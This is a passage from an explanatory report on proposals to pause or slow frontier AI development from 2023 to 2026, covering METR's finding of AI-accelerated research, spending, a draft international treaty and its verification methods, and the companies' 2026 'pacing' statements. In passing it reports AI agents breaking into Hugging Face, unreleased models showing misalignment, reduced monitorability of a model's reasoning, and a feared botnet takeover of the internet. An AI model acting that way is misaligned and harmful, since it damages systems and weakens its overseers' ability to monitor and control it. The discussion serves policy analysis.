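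The evaluation group METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, uses a measure without such a ceiling. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about four minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It grew roughly 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every four to five months.

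The original GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while models without that kind of reasoning have gained six.

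Anyone drafting a compute limit in the spring of 2023 could not easily have foreseen the acceleration that began a year later, which owed much to a technique that the letter's wording barely covered. Sam Altman had made a similar point when he complained that the letter ignored what OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026, AI models were doing part of the research. METR sent staff into Anthropic from August to October to find out how much difference this made. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

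METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's central estimate was a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

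The estimate is more uncertain than its range suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4, either because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on several of the tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers cannot check much of the conclusion.

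Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. That interpretation no longer holds once the company's unreleased models are included. A regulator who relied on released products would have noticed the acceleration late.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what doubling the pace of progress would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She treats a model's capability as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. At the rates given above, compute grew fivefold and efficiency sixfold in a normal year, so capability grew 30-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is 900-fold growth. If compute still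 grows only fivefold, efficiency has to grow 180-fold. Efficiency would then double almost three times as often as before, in line with Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3 times.

She then estimated how much faster the researchers would have to work. Developing new methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. She settled on about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from internal models at about 12 times.

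The agreement between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's model is deliberately simple. A 180-fold efficiency gain in one year is also so far outside past experience that the conversion may be flawed. Test scores could have risen quickly because reinforcement learning suits well-specified tasks, while progress elsewhere was slower. METR warned that the link between its scores and broader ability was uncertain, and found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

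Even at the lower factor of 1.4, a sixfold yearly saving would understate the past year's progress. OpenAI shows signs of the same development. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling about every month by autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A pause on large training runs would not by itself slow this kind of progress much, as long as companies could keep using their existing models for research.

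### Revenue, valuations and capital spending

Spending on compute grew even faster than the largest training run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, or about 90 times its 2023 spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold.

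In early 2023 OpenAI expected about $200 million in revenue for the year, and investors valued it at around $29 billion. Anthropic had almost no revenue and a valuation of about $4 billion. By the spring of 2026 investors had valued OpenAI at more than $800 billion. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, before most of its sales growth that year.

*The Anthropic Trajectory* (2026), an unsigned blog post, puts Anthropic's annualized sales at $35 billion to $40 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion at the end of 2024. It puts OpenAI's at about $25 billion in April. These figures scale up a month's or a quarter's sales to a full year, so for a fast-growing company they are higher than its actual sales over the past year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini,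 grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

Most of the hardware belongs to larger companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about the same in 2023. The total rose to around $230 billion in 2024 and more than $350 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's share includes warehouses. The construction boom had not begun when the letter appeared in 2023, so the four companies would have had few AI projects to cancel.

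Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and finds that the leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute has so far grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip factories and data centres do, and Epoch AI doubts that those could speed up much without dramatic economic changes. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute grew.

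### What stopping would cost now

Six months of compute cost Anthropic about $220 million at its 2023 rate and almost $20 billion at its summer 2026 rate. A developer that stops training still owes much of this money, because it has rented the machines for years ahead. *The Anthropic Trajectory* counts more than $100 billion in such contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. One is with SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer and has rented its entire first Colossus data centre to Anthropic.

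A pause on training would cost less than these contracts' totals suggest, however, because the same chips can serve customers. The pause letter's terms would have allowed a company to move its training machines to that work. Anthropic would have had buyers, since demand through its programming interface had grown about 80-fold in a year, when the company had planned for tenfold. A pause in 2026 would leave the leading companies with tens of billions of dollars a year in sales, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left OpenAI with one young product.

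Debt leaves companies less room to pause. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised about $27 billion in 2025 for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, most of it borrowed. Loan payments are due whether or not the tenant is training models. Lenders also expect demand for chips to keep rising, so a halt with no fixed end would threaten the value of the buildings and, with it, the banks, pension funds and insurers that hold the loans. These institutions would take their concerns to governments. A company can use its reserves to survive a six-month pause, but not the permanent loss of the business it borrowed for.

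Public shareholders add a different kind of pressure. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document required to sell shares to the American public, while OpenAI delayed its own listing. A private company can explain a pause to a few dozen large investors, who may have known its views on safety when they invested, whereas a listed company has to announce it to the whole market at once. The share price reacts within minutes, and if it falls, employees paid partly in shares lose money the same day.

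However, shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to go on, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good and the people its business affects as well as profit. A listing also brings duties that could help outsiders, since a company that misleads its shareholders about its safety policy can end up in court, not just embarrassed. Anthropic had to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

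The money already spent on chips and buildings is also not a reason to continue, because it is gone whatever the company does next. The costs that matter are the rent, interest and wages still to come, and the profits the company would give up. Those are large, but a government could suspend or share them, as many governments did for closed businesses in 2020. Companies can also evidently bear short delays. In late November 2026, Anthropic put off the first training stage of its next model by six weeks, even though it had already filed for its share offering. The growth in investment supports the claim that stopping became much more expensive between 2023 and 2026, but not that it became impossible. It is also weak evidence about how hard stopping would have been in the spring of 2023, because most of these commitments did not exist then.

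### Local votes against data centres

Investors pushed for more construction, but many of the people who would live next to the data centres opposed it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

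The campaigners objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news outlet Capital B. These concerns had little to do with the letter's. Someone who votes against a data centre to protect the local water supply may have no view on AI, and may be content for the company to build it in the next county. Developers have often been able to build elsewhere, and no vote removed a machine that was already running.

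Data centre construction is a part of AI development that outsiders can see and a town can lawfully refuse. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so a refusal in late 2026 affects the computing power available from about the end of 2028. If enough places refuse, there will be too few buildings and too little power for the available chips, and the growth of training compute will slow even if no developer agrees to a limit.

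## Calls for an international halt and the treaties drafted for it

Since March 2023, some opponents of frontier AI have wanted governments to stop the largest training runs worldwide, with no date for resuming them. A town's refusal to host a data centre does not achieve this, because the developer can build elsewhere. One of their most detailed plans, a draft treaty of November 2025, would forbid any training run that uses more than about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. It would also restrict research, because a limit on compute alone would not stop models from improving.

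### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

On 29 March 2023, a day after the pause letter became public, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, and that researchers could not learn from a failed attempt because it would kill everyone, including them.

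He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and ban large training runs worldwide, with no exception for armed forces. They would also track every graphics processor sold and limit the computing power used for training. The limit would fall over the years, because better training methods produce more capable systems with the same computing power.

Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the agreement's members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to run some risk of nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his plan might start. He replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that countries should announce well in advance what they would do so that nobody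 miscalculated.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how dangerous the strikes discussed in Yudkowsky's article would be. One pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, so the two cases were poor evidence about a strike on China. A third, who put the chance of catastrophe from AI below 20 per cent, called the plan "absolutely insane" but said it made sense for someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky.

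### Protests, a book and the Superintelligence Statement

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023. Its members demonstrated for a treaty outside Microsoft's Brussels office that May, at the Bletchley Park summit in November, and in 13 countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The early protests were small, and neither summit produced a limit on training.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists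 broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no time limit, but it covers less. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers could therefore keep training larger models that fell short of that threshold. As with the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", nobody can tell beforehand which training run will cross it. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public consents.

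Even the signatories interpreted the call differently. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. In effect, it asked for a halt to the development of a kind of system that nobody had yet built.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and counted more than 50,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. That is over four times as many as the pause letter had by the autumn of 2023.

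Along with the statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark claimed, based on the second figure, that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because people can want regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

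Tegmark told the Associated Press that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, although all three had signed the extinction-risk statement in 2023. The companies continued developing AI. Meta had named its new AI division Superintelligence Labs that summer.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

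On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order against all five companies would remove one obstacle to stopping, because none could gain on the others by continuing. It would not bind Chinese developers. The plaintiffs also have to persuade a judge that a law about business practices covers developing a product, not just selling it. If the leaders' warnings help the plaintiffs win, other executives will have a reason to say less about the danger in public.

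### The limits in the draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, drafted a treaty that would stop developers in every country, whereas a California court could at most stop American companies. They call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

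| What the limit covers | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Clusters of chips | Above the power of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

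The ceiling of 10^24 operations would have forbidden DeepSeek's V3, which took about three times as much. Scher and colleagues set it below the 2025 frontier because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and to leave a margin in case methods improve.

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their maximum speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need years to complete a prohibited run.

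### How the treaty would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. Other countries would therefore have to join, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to any that did not.

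An Executive Council, initially made up of only the two leading countries, would decide by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately change the limits for 30 days. The two governments could amend the treaty for every member without the others' consent. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI. It would also make quick changes easier, but it gives the other countries little reason to join.

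The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find and register its larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would monitor what the machines were doing and could have them switched off if this was unclear. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, so the treaty is milder on this point than Yudkowsky's proposal to shut the clusters down. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic by Scher and colleagues' own estimates, because their timetable has countries registering clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

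A developer training a model in the permitted middle range would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to consent in writing, on the spot. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, even above the ceiling, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

Members would also have to prevent research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps spread a training run over many small sites, or improves AI chips. Teaching or publishing prohibited research would be forbidden too. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, a figure they extrapolate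 from the 2,708 contributors named for six developers' models.

The closest American precedent is the law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that law violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court might have ruled on the question in 1979, but the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

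If one country suspected another of cheating, the Council could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Members could respond to a country that persisted with sanctions, then sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures also apply to non-members, so the draft treaty now includes the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, on the added conditions that force be proportionate and stop when the threat does. The threat of force is credible against a small country but much less so between the two nuclear powers leading the coalition, whose fear of each other is the main reason for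 inspections.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, and sketch six stages that could lead there:

1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits and start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports and warn each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
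5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it.

Nothing limits training before the fourth stage. Arms control has usually been gradual, but Scher and colleagues also warn that every delay makes a halt harder to verify.

### Which checks exist now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that governments could immediately send inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work, since other agreements already use them. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, because it may one day be possible to train a model across several small sites.

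It is harder to check what a known chip is doing. One method that needs only small changes to existing equipment is to limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, while a model answering a question sends out only a little text. An inspector could therefore allow, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Those chips could still serve customers but not usefully join a large training run.

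Most of the other methods need years of development. Inspectors could rerun part of a company's declared work to check whether the results match, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and no such data centre exists. The speed of a chip's replies to servers around the world could show where it is, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. A tamper-proof processor attached to each existing chip might take less than two years to design and test.

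Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they let inspectors in, since physical access can often replace missing technology. Scher also co-wrote the treaty, so this is not an independent opinion of it. The treaty likewise relies on on-site inspectors until better devices are ready. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected secure monitoring devices inside the chips to take another two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress in the year before.

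### How a halt would end

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines when members should relax a limit on training compute. He starts from the point that such a limit would slow AI progress without pausing it, because developers would keep finding better data and methods. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, as estimated for recent years, a result that needs a prohibited run of 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in about two and a half years. A developer could then get it without permission. The research ban in the draft treaty is meant to prevent this.

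Finke looked for a model in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them defines a goal that would end the agreement once met. Their termination provisions mostly cover how a country can leave early.

He then graded seven ways of deciding when to end the halt. He gave most weight to how accurately each would track the danger, then to how much freedom it would leave each country, how easily members could verify that the condition had been met, and how well similar terms had worked in earlier treaties. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with the danger, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. Waiting for a period without AI accidents is better, but anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident, and a lack of accidents under strict limits proves little about what would happen without those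 limits. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough, and governments may not want to let them decide.

He proposes postponing this question, the hardest one, so that governments do not have to settle it before they sign. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. However, a country that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to end, unless a smaller group of members had the power to decide.

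Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving AI safety problems successfully for several years and agree that their methods work. Strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the technology would also need to be in place. They expect this may take decades.

The two plans also treat withdrawal differently. The draft treaty would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters during that time. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builder has needed for a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started one. He assumes that nobody can switch off another country's chips. Either rule might fail against a determined government, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation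 Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### The objections and the replies

The objection that a government could hide a data centre is partly right. Scher and colleagues reply that intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 H100s and could probably find sites with 10,000 from their size and electricity use, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. They estimate that 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run of 10^24 operations in 12 days and one of GPT-4's size in about eight months, but would need 16 years for one of Grok 4's size. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty quickly, but it could not reach the 2026 frontier unless its owners also had much better methods. The danger from secret sites depends largely on how well the research ban prevents people from developing those methods.

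The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because satellites can't detect a few researchers working on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They argue that most researchers want legal, paid work and would move to other subjects. That seems right, but one important discovery by a group that did not move could undermine the limits with little warning.

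Halting would also mean losing the benefits of better models, in medicine for instance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead. They reply that people would keep the models they have, that specialised AI could keep improving, and that no other industry would accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Many experts put the risk near that figure. But the comparison is fair only if the treaty would remove most of the danger without adding much of its own, such as a war set off by an airstrike.

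Some critics think a halt would hold back safety research. They point out that before 2020, when researchers had no capable language models to study, the field produced mostly theory, and that MIRI has since admitted its efforts failed. The treaty would leave existing models available for study, which is a reasonable answer for the near term, but it is much less clear that decades of work on 2025 models would show how to control a superintelligence.

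The draft treaty would also concentrate power, since governments would gather AI chips in monitored sites and watch researchers, and two of those governments could veto the rest. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, with few ways for anyone to remove them. That is a strong argument if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. People who doubt either will think the treaty would definitely reduce freedom in order to prevent a loss of freedom that is only speculative.

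One of the treaty's assumptions no longer holds. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones, so they saw little harm in letting people use them. They warned that if models became able to do a substantial part of AI research, members would also have to control how people used existing models, by more intrusive means. By the autumn of 2026, METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI assistance. Inspectors would now have to distinguish models used for customer service from models used to develop their successors, even though both can run on the same chips with the same slow network connection.

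## The companies' own calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, AI models that help build their successors led people inside the companies to ask for a slowdown. Such models would also make a treaty harder to enforce. Anthropic called for a way to pause, and more than a thousand employees of the leading developers then asked the US government to help create the tools for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed some of their own work. None of them repeated the 2023 letter's request that every developer stop training larger models.

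### Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so progress accelerates. If each generation of models takes less time to build than the last but safety tests still take several months, testing falls further behind development.

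Anthropic wanted a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause but did not announce a pause of its own. It planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI and make companies test their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted officials to be able to block models that were too dangerous, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This was close to the licensing agency Sam Altman had proposed to Congress three years earlier.

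The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause made some researchers suspicious. Only days earlier, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. Scientific American reported that such warnings can look like a business strategy to sceptics. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement.

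METR's finding in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI, supports the warning. A company about to sell shares benefits if people think its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, but that motive is weak evidence about whether the warning was right.

### The staff statement of July 2026

Employees of several developers took up the idea in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 29 July, 1,171 people had signed it.

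The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

The signatories wanted an option, but their statement gives no threshold or date for using it and no length of delay. It places no duty on them or their employers.

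The 2026 signatories include Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Several of them help decide which models their companies train. Nobody who ran a leading developer had signed the 2023 pause letter.

Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it without waiting for the government. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that efforts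 to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks.

These comments are some of the best evidence that people inside the companies see their situation as a collective trap. They are weaker evidence of the companies' own positions, because everyone commented in a personal capacity. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that by August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed the letter. Axios called the word "more anodyne", and that blandness helps explain how easily it spread.

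### OpenAI's pause in August

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported security breaches involving their own AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Separately, OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which its Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

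OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During that time, staff strengthened the models' training environments, attacked those environments to find weaknesses, and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of OpenAI's research on Astra and on cybersecurity also remained paused until the company could meet stricter security rules.

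OpenAI therefore paused one stage of training and some of its research. Its stated reason applied to internal work as well as releases. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Most rules that governments had adopted by 2025 took effect only when a company released a model, which would have been too late to address these risks.

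Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work. He also told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes worked against their developers' intended goals. Fortune reported that OpenAI presented the two weeks as evidence that it was already "pacing model development".

The pause kept Astra off the market only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release the model broadly but give its strongest cyber tools only to selected testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and OpenAI now classified it as critical outright. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a web browser and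 in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working attacks on them.

OpenAI's promise to halt had some effect, because the company stopped some work, added safeguards and limited access in response to a finding of danger. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were adequate, and it was rewriting the framework in the same weeks. Astra was the first model to reach the highest danger level, and InfoQ noted that OpenAI's safety report described a substantial decline in how well people could monitor it by reading its written reasoning, which is one kind of safeguard.

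Anthropic took the opposite position on 14 August, arguing in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought OpenAI had set a useful example. She saw pacing less as a fixed delay than as companies taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

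Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. One step in the usual argument against a company stopping alone is that its researchers would leave for a company that continues. If Freedman is right, a company that continued in August 2026 also risked losing researchers.

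OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, and it later delayed the listing. The delay postponed when it would have to explain a pause to public shareholders, but did not slow its research.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

About four weeks after Anthropic had said it did not need a pause, its chief executive called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, if as badly aligned as the ones that had broken into Hugging Face, might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

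He thought blaming OpenAI was not enough. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. The forecast of six to twelve months is his own judgment, but his first reason has better support because METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic that autumn.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

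1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

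Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and study the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI had made the same commitment.

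In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and nobody outside the company could check. Evaluators with access to its offices and computers could have checked, but they could not have stopped OpenAI from starting later, because the role Amodei describes is to observe and report.

The second step may conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The companies therefore had a real reason to turn to the government, though they could also use the legal risk as an excuse to wait.

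For the third step, Amodei wanted to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety. These aims conflict to some extent, since China has long objected to the controls.

He wrote that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm that they have. He did not take pacing to mean halting training or technical progress. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But he believed a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023.

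OpenAI had published its own position a few days before. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support international rules for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that held back its models. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks have significant costs. He was describing a slowdown caused by careful work, while Amodei's second step would set limits directly.

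### The November proposals

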